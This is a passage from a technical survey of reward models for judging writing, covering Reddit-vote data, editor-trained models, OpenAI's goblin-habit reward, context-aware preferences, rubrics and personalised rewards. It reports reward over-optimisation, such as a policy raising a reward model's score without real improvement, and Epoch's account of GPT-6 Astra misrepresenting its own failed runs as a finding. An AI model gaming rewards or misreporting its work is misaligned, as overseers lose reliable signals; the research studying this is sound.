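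To test whether the reward model could also judge machine-written stories, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 crowd workers compared them. The workers chose the reward model's favourite 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing. So some of what the reward model had learned carried over to new stories. But the workers saw only its best and worst picks, and they would probably agree with it less often on pairs it ranked closer together.

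### What votes measure besides quality

LitBench infers preferences between stories from Reddit upvotes. Readers can upvote one story without opening the other, so the two groups of voters may only partly overlap. The vote counts can also be small. Under LitBench's rules, a story with 14 votes can beat one with 10, but if 24 votes were split at random between two equally appealing stories, the gap would be at least that large more than half the time.

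Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people also upvote for social reasons, such as altruism or expressing their individuality. An author's following or a prominent place on the page could also add votes, and the filters don't remove either effect.

The votes also reflect Reddit's users, who reportedly skew male, educated and middle-aged. In 50 pairs that the researchers read, the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a clever joke, while many losing ones were dry or confusing. Grammatical errors did not generally distinguish winners from losers. A reward model that has learned to favour twists, which suit short stories on a forum, may undervalue a quiet story.

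The team tried six prompts for the LLM judges, and in three of them asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. "More upvotes" describes the label more accurately than "quality" does. The difference matters most in training, where a policy can learn whatever the reward model has learned, as happened with the "galactic" stories.

### Editors' corrections

An edited text is better than the original, at least in the editor's opinion, and the two differ only where the editor saw a reason to change something.

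Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and expert writers edited. Each paragraph had about eight edits and a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The best reward model was a small one based on ModernBERT, which processes text but doesn't generate it. It learned both to predict a paragraph's score and to pick the edited version over the original. Versions based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did worse.

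The researchers tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets. Experts judged the comparisons in four of them, and ordinary users voted in the fifth, which came from Arena. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Human v. AI | Edited AI text | Long stories | Arena votes | Human v. human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit-trained reward model | 99.8 | 72.6 | 80.6 | 51.0 | 67.3 | 74.3 |
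| Pangram, a detector of AI text | 100.0 | 56.5 | 72.6 | 48.4 | 47.3 | 65.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 67.7 | 41.4 | 85.4 | 59.6 | 67.5 | 64.3 |
| Skywork 8B, a general reward model | 90.3 | 54.2 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 34.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 37.8 | 56.2 | 55.4 | 47.7 | 40.9 |

The 74.3% average probably overstates how well the reward model judges prose. It counts all five datasets equally, and weighting them by number of pairs gives about 70%. The near-perfect score on human against AI writing may come from recognising machine text, since Pangram, which only detects machine text, scored 100%. On pairs of human passages, the reward model was no better than o3, which had no special training. Its clearest advantage was on edited AI text, the kind of writing it was trained on.

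The reward model did no better than guessing on the Arena votes. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that crowd votes may be noisy, but o3 got almost 60% of these pairs right, so the votes contain some pattern the edit-trained model missed. Editors and chatbot users may want different things. An editor might cut a sentence that explains the point of a scene, while a user might like it. If so, a company would need to decide whose taste to follow before choosing a reward model.

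The researchers also used the reward model to improve drafts. They fine-tuned a language model on the editors' changes so that it could find and rewrite weak phrases. It produced 20 edited versions of each draft, and the researchers selected the one the reward model scored highest. For each of 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, three writers from a group of nine professionals then ranked the original, the selected version and a random edited version that had scored at least as well as the original.

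The selected version had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original, so choosing among the edits helped more than editing alone. The writers agreed with the reward model in 66% of comparisons, and in 72.2% when its scores were more than one point apart. An individual writer agreed with it 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when the gap was above three points. A developer could therefore treat small differences in score as ties.

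Corrections to machine prose give little information about what makes writing excellent. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore added to the training data 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, all scored 7.5. When the prompts contained little detail, the retrained model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and language models between 4.8 and 6.6. These results partly reflect the added scores, which were based on the writers' standing rather than an assessment of the paragraphs.

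### Ratings of separate qualities

Another approach is to break a quality into parts and train a reward model for each. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) did this for feedback on stories in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three small reward models on 1,920 feedback texts that people had rated on whether they address the story's biggest problem (priority), apply only to that story (specificity), and give suggestions that would improve it (actionability).

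Five people with experience of writing or editing then rated 600 new feedback texts. The combined reward had a correlation of 0.43 with their ratings of overall constructiveness, compared with 0.38 for a majority vote of three LLM judges. With 600 texts, a gap that small could be due to chance. The combined reward had a clearer advantage for actionability (0.42 against 0.23) and specificity (0.53 against 0.38). The raters agreed only weakly, which probably limits how well any model could predict their ratings.

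The researchers also used the average of the three rewards to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to write feedback. The raters' score for constructiveness rose from 3.55 to 3.69 out of 5. Training on the actionability reward alone raised it to 4.01, and that model also got the highest ratings for priority and specificity.

The priority reward may explain why the combination did less well. Training on all three rewards raised the priority model's score from about 0.67 to 0.87, averaged over three collections of stories, but the raters' score for priority barely changed, from 4.23 to 4.24. The policy seems to have learned to raise the priority model's score without getting better at finding the main problem. Separate scores make this kind of over-optimisation easier to see, because a developer can compare each with human ratings.

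### The "Nerdy" reward and its goblins

OpenAI used a narrow reward on a much larger scale, training its models with one meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT offered. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) identifies this reward as a source of the models' increasing use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors.

The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked to include them in the check. Since the launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, but the level did not seem especially alarming.

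The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy". The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it. The personality's instructions called for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". That might encourage whimsy, but the instructions OpenAI quotes do not mention goblins.

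To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the "Nerdy" reward tended to score outputs with either word higher. This figure doesn't show how much higher, but the example of opening compliments showed that a small bonus can be enough.

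OpenAI gave this reward only when the "Nerdy" instructions were present. But as creature mentions increased under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same relative proportion without them. For example, if a habit grows from 1% to 10% of responses with a persona, the same relative growth would take it from 0.01% to 0.1% of responses without the persona. This explains how the habit could spread beyond "Nerdy" responses even though most mentions of goblins still appeared in them.

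Reused training data may have spread the habit of mentioning creatures further. Developers often train later models on text that earlier ones produced. According to OpenAI, some of the playful outputs that earned high rewards mentioned creatures, so the model began to mention them more often. Some of its outputs were then used as fine-tuning examples, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

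OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures such as goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a "Nerdy" setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. When employees noticed the habit while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it, which changes what the model writes but leaves the learned habit in place. OpenAI later published a command for users who wanted the goblins back.

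The same-task comparisons are good evidence that the reward favoured creatures, and the tracking during training suggests that the habit spread beyond the personality. The evidence on reused data is weaker. OpenAI found creatures in that data but reports no training run without them, so it is unclear how much the data contributed.

A habit rewarded in one persona can spread beyond it because the same parameters produce the model's responses with or without that persona. If the reward applies only under the "Nerdy" instructions, it does not discourage the habit elsewhere. A developer who trains a persona therefore needs to check the model's style with the persona switched off, preferably before release.

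### Keeping a reward to one topic

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) deliberately included responses that mentioned goblins for 5% of the prompts in their fine-tuning examples and 5% in their preference data. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on this data mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of test questions. When asked to explain sarcoidosis to a five-year-old, for example, it described a "goblin party" in the lungs. A habit found in a small share of the training data can therefore become far more common in a model's answers.

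The researchers could largely prevent this during training. One method, reward shaping, adjusts the reward according to how strongly a response shows a chosen trait. Another leaves the goblin words out of the training calculation, but it worked less well for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness, which don't depend on particular words.

They also used reward shaping to add a trait to only one kind of writing. To measure how poetic a response was, they instructed the model to be poetic and then to be the opposite, and took the difference between its average internal representations in the two cases. They trained the model by DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs, but encouraged poetic language only in the roughly 6,400 pairs (2.4%) where a language model had classified the chosen response as fiction, poetry, lyrics or a screenplay.

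The trained model's creative writing became less formulaic and contained more imagery and metaphor. On a creative-writing benchmark scored by a language model, the model scored 40 Elo points above ordinary DPO, equivalent to winning about 56% of comparisons. Bhalla and colleagues describe its responses to other prompts as near-identical to those of the ordinary model. Its average accuracy on 17 reasoning tasks changed by 0.07 percentage points.

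This suggests that a reward's effect can stay mostly within one topic, at least through a single round of training. But the reasoning scores are weak evidence about style, because a model can solve a logic puzzle and still put a stray metaphor in the answer. Counting poetic phrases in emails and factual answers would be a better test. The other 97.6% of the pairs may also have helped by continuing to train the model's usual style on other topics.

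In other experiments in the same paper, however, when the researchers tried to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold text, they often reduced others too, including emoji, tables and dashes. Many of their methods seemed to act on a general "style" instead of the one feature they had targeted.

The researchers also tried to remove habits the model learned from the preference data for particular kinds of prompt. After ordinary DPO, for example, the model's score for praising users' physics questions rose from 1.32 to 2.18 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the strongest reward shaping lowered it only to 1.80. Of the four habits they targeted, only the invention of web links on sensitive topics fell by a statistically reliable amount, and most of the invented links remained. The researchers think these habits were hard to isolate because they overlap with behaviour the model learns from the rest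 of the data.

The poetic experiment also did not feed the model's outputs back into later training, so it did not test whether a style confined to one topic would stay there after several generations of models had learned from one another's text. OpenAI suspects that its goblins spread through this kind of training.

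## Expectations that come with a task, and written criteria for them

A reward model trained on one kind of writing can still miss what a particular document is for. When a hospital sends a patient home, a doctor writes a discharge note to the patient's general practitioner (GP), who takes over the care. Suppose a 76-year-old man has spent five days in hospital with pneumonia. The illness injured his kidneys, so the ward stopped his blood pressure tablet, ramipril, which can make such an injury worse. The doctor gives a language model the records and types, "Write a discharge note."

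One 400-word draft recounts the five days in order, explains what pneumonia is, lists every blood result, says the team reviewed his regular medicines, and offers further help if needed. The other takes three lines: "Ramipril stopped because of kidney injury, creatinine 190, usually 95. GP please repeat bloods in one week and restart if back to normal. Sputum culture outstanding, ward will phone."

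An annotator with no medical training would probably choose the first draft, which is clearer and kinder. The GP needs the second.

| What the GP needs | What can happen without it | Why a lay annotator would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Which regular drugs the ward stopped, and why | The GP's computer keeps issuing ramipril | "Medicines reviewed" reads as complete |
| Who repeats the blood test, and when | Ward and GP each leave it to the other | "Follow up as needed" sounds responsible |
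| Which results are still outstanding | Nobody reads the sputum culture | A missing result leaves no gap in the prose |
| No long list of normal results | The GP has to hunt for the one thing to do | Extra detail looks thorough |

The prompt mentions none of these requirements, because the doctor who typed it takes them for granted, and the annotator can't ask a GP. The reward model learns from this choice, along with thousands of choices about recipes and cover letters, that people like full explanations and a courteous tone. It then scores discharge notes the same way, even though nobody decided that a GP wants pneumonia explained. A current language model could very likely list the requirements if asked, but training on this reward would still push it towards the longer draft.

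Disagreement between annotators sometimes reveals the problem, as it did for the underspecified prompts that Zhang and colleagues found. In this case it might not, because ten lay annotators could all prefer the wrong note.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) borrow the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "basic" value judgements, which are supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" ones, which some further fact could overturn. They think many, perhaps most, preference pairs ask for non-basic judgements. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking.

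### One employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on requirements of this kind by giving them its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives the results for November 2026. None of the six models, which included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though two of them lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

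*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch scored an earlier round, in October. Each score is the share of rubric items that a model's work met. The rubric lists what Epoch would evaluate an employee on, and 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% each. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The items that a model meets may also be the easier ones, so 65% doesn't mean that a task is two-thirds automated.

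In the failure most relevant here, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart with too much information to communicate well, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. The expectation was implicit in the examples, and the model did not pick it up. Other failures had little to do with expectations. GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs in a pilot experiment returned no answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models under test. An average score combines both kinds of failure, so the test can't show how much the models would gain from better instructions.

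The one clear success was basic chart-making. Epoch removed this task from the test because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and staff have partly automated that step. In general, the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that required judgement or inferring a pattern from examples.

### Inferring the context, then judging within it

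Pitis and colleagues propose splitting the reward model's task into two steps. The first is to work out the context, meaning whatever the prompt leaves out about the reader or the purpose. The second is to judge the responses within that context.

In their model a user has an intent, and the prompt only partly specifies it. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two responses to a prompt. Let Δ_z be the difference when the context is z, and p(z) the probability of that context given the prompt. Then Δ is the average of the Δ_z, weighted by p(z). A hat marks the reward model's estimate of each quantity. Adding and subtracting Σ p(z) Δ̂_z inside the error, and using the fact that the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, gives

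|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first sum is the error in judging responses once the context is known. The second is the error in guessing the context, which is weighted more heavily when the choice depends more on the context.

Suppose that 80% of discharge notes go to a GP and 20% to the patient. The terse draft is better by 2 points for a GP, and the long one is better by 3 for a patient. The true average difference is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0 in favour of the terse draft. A reward model that scores both drafts correctly for each reader but assigns the two readers equal probability gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, and picks the long draft. Its error of 1.5 comes entirely from the second sum.

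A developer can shift difficulty between finding the context and judging the responses by choosing how much the context includes. With no context, all the difficulty is in the judging. If the context can be "the preferred response is this one", judging is trivial, but finding the context is as hard as writing the response. Pitis and colleagues hope that something in between, such as a sentence about the reader, is easier than either extreme. If so, it might be more useful for annotators to write contexts than to rank responses to vague prompts.

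The plan requires reward models that score responses according to context. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo generate prompts with two responses and two contexts, each favouring a different response. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A pupil in a nutrition class needs the response about vitamins and history, while a pupil in a business competition needs the one about sales. Each context came in two forms, a criterion for judging the responses and a scenario that only describes the situation. People agreed with the intended answers on at least 95 of 100 samples of each form.

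The researchers also fine-tuned a reward model on about 34,000 examples, including training data of this kind. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Without the context, every model scored about 50% on the first two columns, as the design ensures. The last three columns use 1,000 real votes from Arena.

| Model | Criterion given | Scenario given | Arena, no context | Arena, guessed context | Arena, context inferred from the vote |
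|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 86.7 | 74.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 85.9 |
| The same model, fine-tuned on contexts | 98.5 | 96.2 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 92.5 | 81.1 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 89.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 | 72.0 | 77.1 | 85.8 |

The three models without special training lost between 11 and 15 points when they had to work out the criterion from a scenario. People mostly reveal their expectations this way, for example by mentioning that a note is for a GP rather than listing what GPs need. Fine-tuning nearly closed the gap, though GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training and the test scenarios, so real situations may be harder.

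On the Arena votes, the fine-tuned model gained less than one point when given a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the prompt and the two responses. It gained almost 14 points when GPT-4 had also seen which response the user chose, but this gain is inflated because the context could give away the choice. The smaller gain still matters because a deployed system has only the guessed context. On this evidence, judging responses within a known context is much easier than inferring the context.

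General reward models can also disregard a context they are given. When the researchers told the models that they were collecting examples of bad responses and that worse responses should get higher ratings, the ordinary Mistral reward model still preferred the user's original choice on 65% of Arena pairs. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, did so on 72%. Following the instruction would have put both well below 50%. Fine-tuning Mistral on contexts lowered its figure only to 52%, while GPT-4 Turbo's was 39%. Models that disregard such an explicit instruction would probably also disregard a mild remark that the reader is a busy GP.

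### Scoring one criterion at a time

A rubric avoids some of the guessing by stating the requirements. The judge gives the response a score s_k between 0 and 1 on each criterion k, and each criterion has a weight w_k. The reward is the weighted average:

S = (w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_n s_n) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n)

For the discharge note, a hospital might give 4 points for naming the stopped drug and the reason, 3 for saying who repeats the blood test and when, 2 for listing test results still pending, and 1 for prose that a patient could follow. The long draft scores 0.1 and the terse one 0.9. Training can then use S in place of a reward model's score.

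The formula lets a response make up for failing one criterion by meeting others, which is wrong for some requirements. A note that leaves out ramipril but does everything else scores 0.6. A note that names the drug and reads well, but omits the blood test and the outstanding result, scores 0.5. The first note scores higher, but it could put the patient back in hospital. A developer who considers naming the drug essential has to multiply the total by that criterion's score, so that a note without it gets zero reward.

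Criteria help most when they describe the actual difference between two responses, as they did for Jia and colleagues' model, which takes criteria as input. They help much less when a system has to write its own criteria from the prompt, as Xu and colleagues' system did.

Criteria written by a capable model can even lead a judge to prefer the wrong text. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, took good academic papers, removed one section from each, and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. When each model compared the two versions directly, it preferred the machine's section to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the researchers had GPT-5.6 write rubrics for each missing section and used those to judge the two versions, the machine's section won every time.

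The rubrics were long checklists of the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. A machine-written introduction that restated material from the whole paper met most of the criteria, while the human-written one lost points for material its author had left out on purpose. The long discharge note would also score well on such a checklist.

### Criteria learned from expert writing

Li and colleagues at Meta respond with reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR). The method assumes that a published expert's version of a passage is better than a model's, and searches for criteria that rate the expert's version higher.

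The search adjusts a single instruction, which tells a language model how to write a rubric for the missing passage. A second model, the optimiser, receives the current instruction, the average gap between the human and machine scores, and the examples where the machine section still scores higher. It then rewrites the instruction to raise the human scores relative to the machine scores, and is instructed to do so "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". A length limit forces it to merge criteria instead of adding more. The first trial used sections from eight papers for the search and from five for checking. Over seven rounds, the average score of the human sections in the checking set rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and that of the machine sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

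The learned criteria reward sections that serve their own purpose, contain only carefully selected content, and give precise detail within their scope. Good academic authors follow these rules but rarely state them when requesting an introduction. The search recovered some of the task's unstated expectations from finished examples, without new annotation.

To check whether the optimiser had only found a way to recognise human text, good or bad, the researchers scored human papers of different quality against GPT-5.6. Well-written human papers led by 1.39 points, middling ones by 0.95 and poor ones by 0.37. Criteria that detected only human authorship should not favour the better papers, so these criteria seem to track quality at least in part.

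Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, using the rubric score as the reward. A larger Qwen model judged the outputs during training, and GPT-5.6 judged them during testing. The scores in the table are scaled so that the human originals get 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of academic papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
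| Continuing a literary story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

For stories and Wikipedia, the model was tested on the same learned rubrics it was trained on, so it should be expected to do well. The academic result is stronger because the researchers trained the model on two sets of criteria and tested it on a third. They learned the three sets in succession, each aimed at the current model's remaining faults. On the third set, training raised the model's score from 8.4 to 9.6, level with Claude Opus 5.5.

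People judged two of the three tasks. In blind comparisons on the researchers' own papers, they preferred the trained model's section to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. For stories, the result was 19 to 1. Margins this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The untrained model tended to squeeze a whole paper into each section, and in fiction it drifted from the author's style and used stale similes, such as air that "hung over the table like a warm cloth". But the judges had devised the method and knew what kind of improvement to expect. Nobody outside the project has judged the writing, and no person has compared it with the human originals or with the stronger commercial models.

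Good criteria also need a judge that can apply them. Even with the learned rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B ranked machine-written stories and Wikipedia sections above human-written ones, while the stronger judges ranked the human-written ones higher. The researchers attribute part of the weak Wikipedia result to the judge used in training.

### Learning from annotators' reasons

When annotators write down why one response is better, they provide some of the information that a choice alone leaves out. These critiques are expensive, so most preference pairs lack them. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate project at Tsinghua University and Tencent, used 12,000 pairs with human critiques to improve training on another 48,000 pairs that recorded only the annotator's choice.

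The method trains a generative reward model to write a critique before its verdict. Developers usually reward such a model only for reaching the right verdict. With only two possible verdicts, a worthless critique is followed by the right one about half the time, and training then reinforces that critique.

EnGRICH adds a helper model that exists only during training. One part of the helper has learned from the human critiques to list the key points that a sound critique of a given pair should cover. Another part checks the reward model's critique against the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m matched points, u missing and e incorrect, the quality of the critique is

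q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. Misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. The reward for the whole judgement is 0 if the verdict is wrong and 1 + λq if it is right, where q is the quality of the critique and λ sets its weight. The researchers gave no credit for critique quality when the verdict was wrong because they feared that the model would otherwise learn to get rewards for plausible critiques whatever it concluded.

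If every attempt at a pair reaches the wrong verdict, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. The helper then shows the model which points one of its critiques missed or got wrong, without revealing the right answer, and the model tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, it replaces the failed one in training.

The researchers tested the method on seven benchmarks, two of them about writing. LitBench uses the Reddit story votes, and WQ-Arena comes from the writing comparisons that Chakrabarty and colleagues assembled. The table gives accuracy for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

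| Training | LitBench | WQ-Arena | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward for the right verdict only | 66.7% | 61.9% | 67.4% |
| EnGRICH | 69.6% | 65.2% | 70.3% |

Rewarding the verdict alone did not improve judgements of stories, but adding the critiques raised scores on each writing test by about three points. The gain on stories is modest compared with the 78% that a smaller scalar model reached in the LitBench study after training on those votes alone. The critiques also improved. GPT-5.5 judged that 17% of correct verdicts rested on an unreliable critique with the full method, and 26% without the reward for critique quality.

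A reward model trained this way also produced a better policy. After 100 training steps against it, a small Qwen model's score on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 15.2 to 21.4, compared with 19.2 after training against the verdict-only reward model. On a test of following precise instructions, the EnGRICH version raised the score from 84.8% to 87.1%, while the verdict-only version lowered it to 83.7%.

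Critiques record an annotator's reasons, but the annotator may still be the wrong reader to judge the text. Someone who chose the long discharge note would write that it was thorough and easy to follow, and EnGRICH would learn that reason and apply it to thousands of other pairs.

### What a rubric leaves out

Training on a rubric doesn't reward a policy for preserving a quality that the rubric omits. In the story experiment at Meta, the human authors' sentences averaged 17 words, and the model's averaged 13 before training. After training on the learned rubric, the model's sentences averaged 27 words, and it wrote about half as many paragraphs as the authors. Semicolons went from far too rare to too common. The rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but the rhythm of the prose ended up further from the authors' than it started.

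The researchers then added a small program that measured such features and rewarded the model for staying close to the human text. The average sentence length returned to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the change had not affected the judge's scores. But the program has the same weakness as the rubric, because it protects only the features someone chose to measure.

Length causes a similar problem. Without a length limit in the prompt, models wrote academic sections two or three times as long as the originals, and these longer sections tended to earn higher rubric scores. Li and colleagues at Meta therefore set the length in every task. A developer who adopts the criteria without the limit would probably get long sections.

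Writing new criteria as faults appear, as Baldo and colleagues did with penalties, helps, but criteria that separate expert prose from one model's habits may not separate it from another's. After training on the first set of academic criteria, the Qwen model's score on that set rose from 8.1 to 11.0, above the human originals. Its score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0, partly because the optimiser designed that set to expose this model's faults. But the second set failed as a general standard. Eight of the ten models tested on it scored higher than the human authors, including GPT-5.6 with 11.5. The headline figures don't show this because they report each model's lowest score on the three sets.

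Experts may also disagree while using the same rubric. Suppose one discharge note names the stopped drug and arranges the blood test but does nothing else on the list. Another arranges the test, lists the outstanding result and reads clearly, but omits the drug. With the hospital's weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first note scores 0.7 and the second 0.6. A second doctor, whose patients read their own notes, might prefer weights of 3, 3, 2 and 2, which would reverse the scores. The doctors agree about what each note contains and differ by one point on two of the weights. They could also share the weights and disagree about whether "repeat bloods soon" counts as saying when.

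Such differences remain even when raters are told which qualities to judge. Stahl and colleagues' raters scored named qualities of story feedback and still agreed only weakly. Averaging experts' scores would hide the disagreement, much as training on pooled preference pairs does. RL-XAR compares each machine text with a single expert's version, so it doesn't measure whether another expert would have written the passage differently.

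A hospital can settle the dispute because it has the authority to decide what its discharge notes must contain. Nobody has that authority over short stories, and two good editors may reasonably use different rubrics for them.

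## How a reward model is fitted to one person

When nobody has the authority to set one standard for everyone, a developer can try to predict each user's choices separately. A personalised reward model takes information about the user as input, along with the prompt and the response, so it can score the same text differently for different users.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the benefit of fitting a reward model to one person as a game. A player picks one of two responses, then meets a random user and wins if that user prefers the response picked. Suppose 70% of users choose a formal cover letter nine times out of ten, and the other 30% choose a casual one just as often. A player who picks before meeting the user should always pick the formal letter, and wins 66% of the time. A player who meets the user first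 can pick the letter that user usually prefers, and wins 90% of the time. Meeting the user first never lowers the chance of winning, but it raises it only if users differ in which response they usually prefer.

A real system can't observe taste and has to infer it from a few past choices, often between 5 and 15. Each choice is also ambiguous. If someone picks a short reply that also agrees with their politics, the choice doesn't show whether they picked it for its length or its content. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem preference attribution.

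The most direct design is a separate reward model for every user, trained only on that person's choices. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) point out in *PAL* that this takes a lot of data from each user, and that the resulting model doesn't carry over to anyone else. A less demanding version keeps an ordinary reward model and refits only its last layer to the user. Barreto and colleagues tried this with ten choices per user, and it predicted no better than the unadapted model. Apparently, training on pooled choices had not captured the features on which people differ.

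The other designs learn from many people's data how tastes or writing styles vary, then use a little of the new user's data to find out which apply. Most need ordinary preference pairs, each labelled with an anonymous code for the person who made the choice. Each method's developers reported the accuracies given here, and rival teams have sometimes measured lower ones.

### A vector for each user

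*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) describes personalised RLHF (P-RLHF), which gives each known user a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the reward model. In the method's basic form, a user's vector is the sum of a shared generic vector and a personal offset.

The vector can go in front of the reward model's input text, like an extra, invented word, and influence how the model processes everything after it. It can instead serve as the model's final layer, which turns the model's representation of the response into a score. The experiments used the first option.

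Training scores each preference pair twice, once with the user's own vector (r_u) and once with the generic one (r_0):

loss = −α log σ(r_u,chosen − r_u,rejected) − (1 − α) log σ(r_0,chosen − r_0,rejected)

The second term preserves what users have in common. Without it, when α is 1, the personalised model did worse than an ordinary reward model. With α at 0.5, the personalised model predicted 61.7% of the choices ten annotators made between Reddit summaries, compared with 60.3% for the ordinary model. The ten annotators had supplied 23,292 training comparisons in total.

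A new user gets only the generic vector, which requires no data from them. Learning a personal vector would require some of the user's choices and further training, which the researchers did not test.

### Shared scores and personal weights

A vector with thousands of entries is hard to learn from ten choices. P-RLHF therefore has a second form, in which every user's vector is a mixture of a few shared ones. If the vector serves as the final layer, the reward becomes

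r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. The language model represents them together as e(x, y), a column of D numbers. The raised T turns that column into a row so that it can be multiplied by V, a table with D rows and K columns. Each column of V converts the representation into one score, so e(x, y)ᵀV is a list of K scores that are the same for everyone. The K numbers in w_u are user u's weights on those scores. If D is 4,096 and K is 5, V holds 20,480 numbers shared by all users, and each new user adds only five.

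This is called a low-rank model because, in a table of every user's reward for every response, each user's row would be a mixture of the same K rows. Recommender systems use the same structure to predict what someone will like from a few of their own ratings and many ratings from other people.

Suppose two shared scores measure brevity and warmth, and response A scores 2 points higher than B on brevity but 1 point lower on warmth. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives different predictions for two users.

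| Weight on brevity | Weight on warmth | Difference in reward, A − B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7 | 0.33 |

The same formula can be used to infer a user's weights from their choices. If a new user sees three pairs like this one and picks the warmer response each time, that result is about 38 times as likely under the second set of weights as under the first. In practice, training finds the K scores that best explain many people's choices but doesn't name the scores or their weights, so a developer has to work out afterwards what each score measures.

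*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula in almost its simplest form. It takes the representation e(x, y) from an existing, frozen reward model and learns only the table V and the training users' weights. The loss averages over each user's pairs before it averages over users, so someone who made many choices doesn't count for more than someone who made few. For a new user, the system freezes V and fits the weights to that person's choices.

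LoRe was tested on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. Given about four examples from each of 643 new users, it predicted 71.0% of their other choices, while a single reward model trained on everyone predicted 61.0%.

#### Users who dislike what others like

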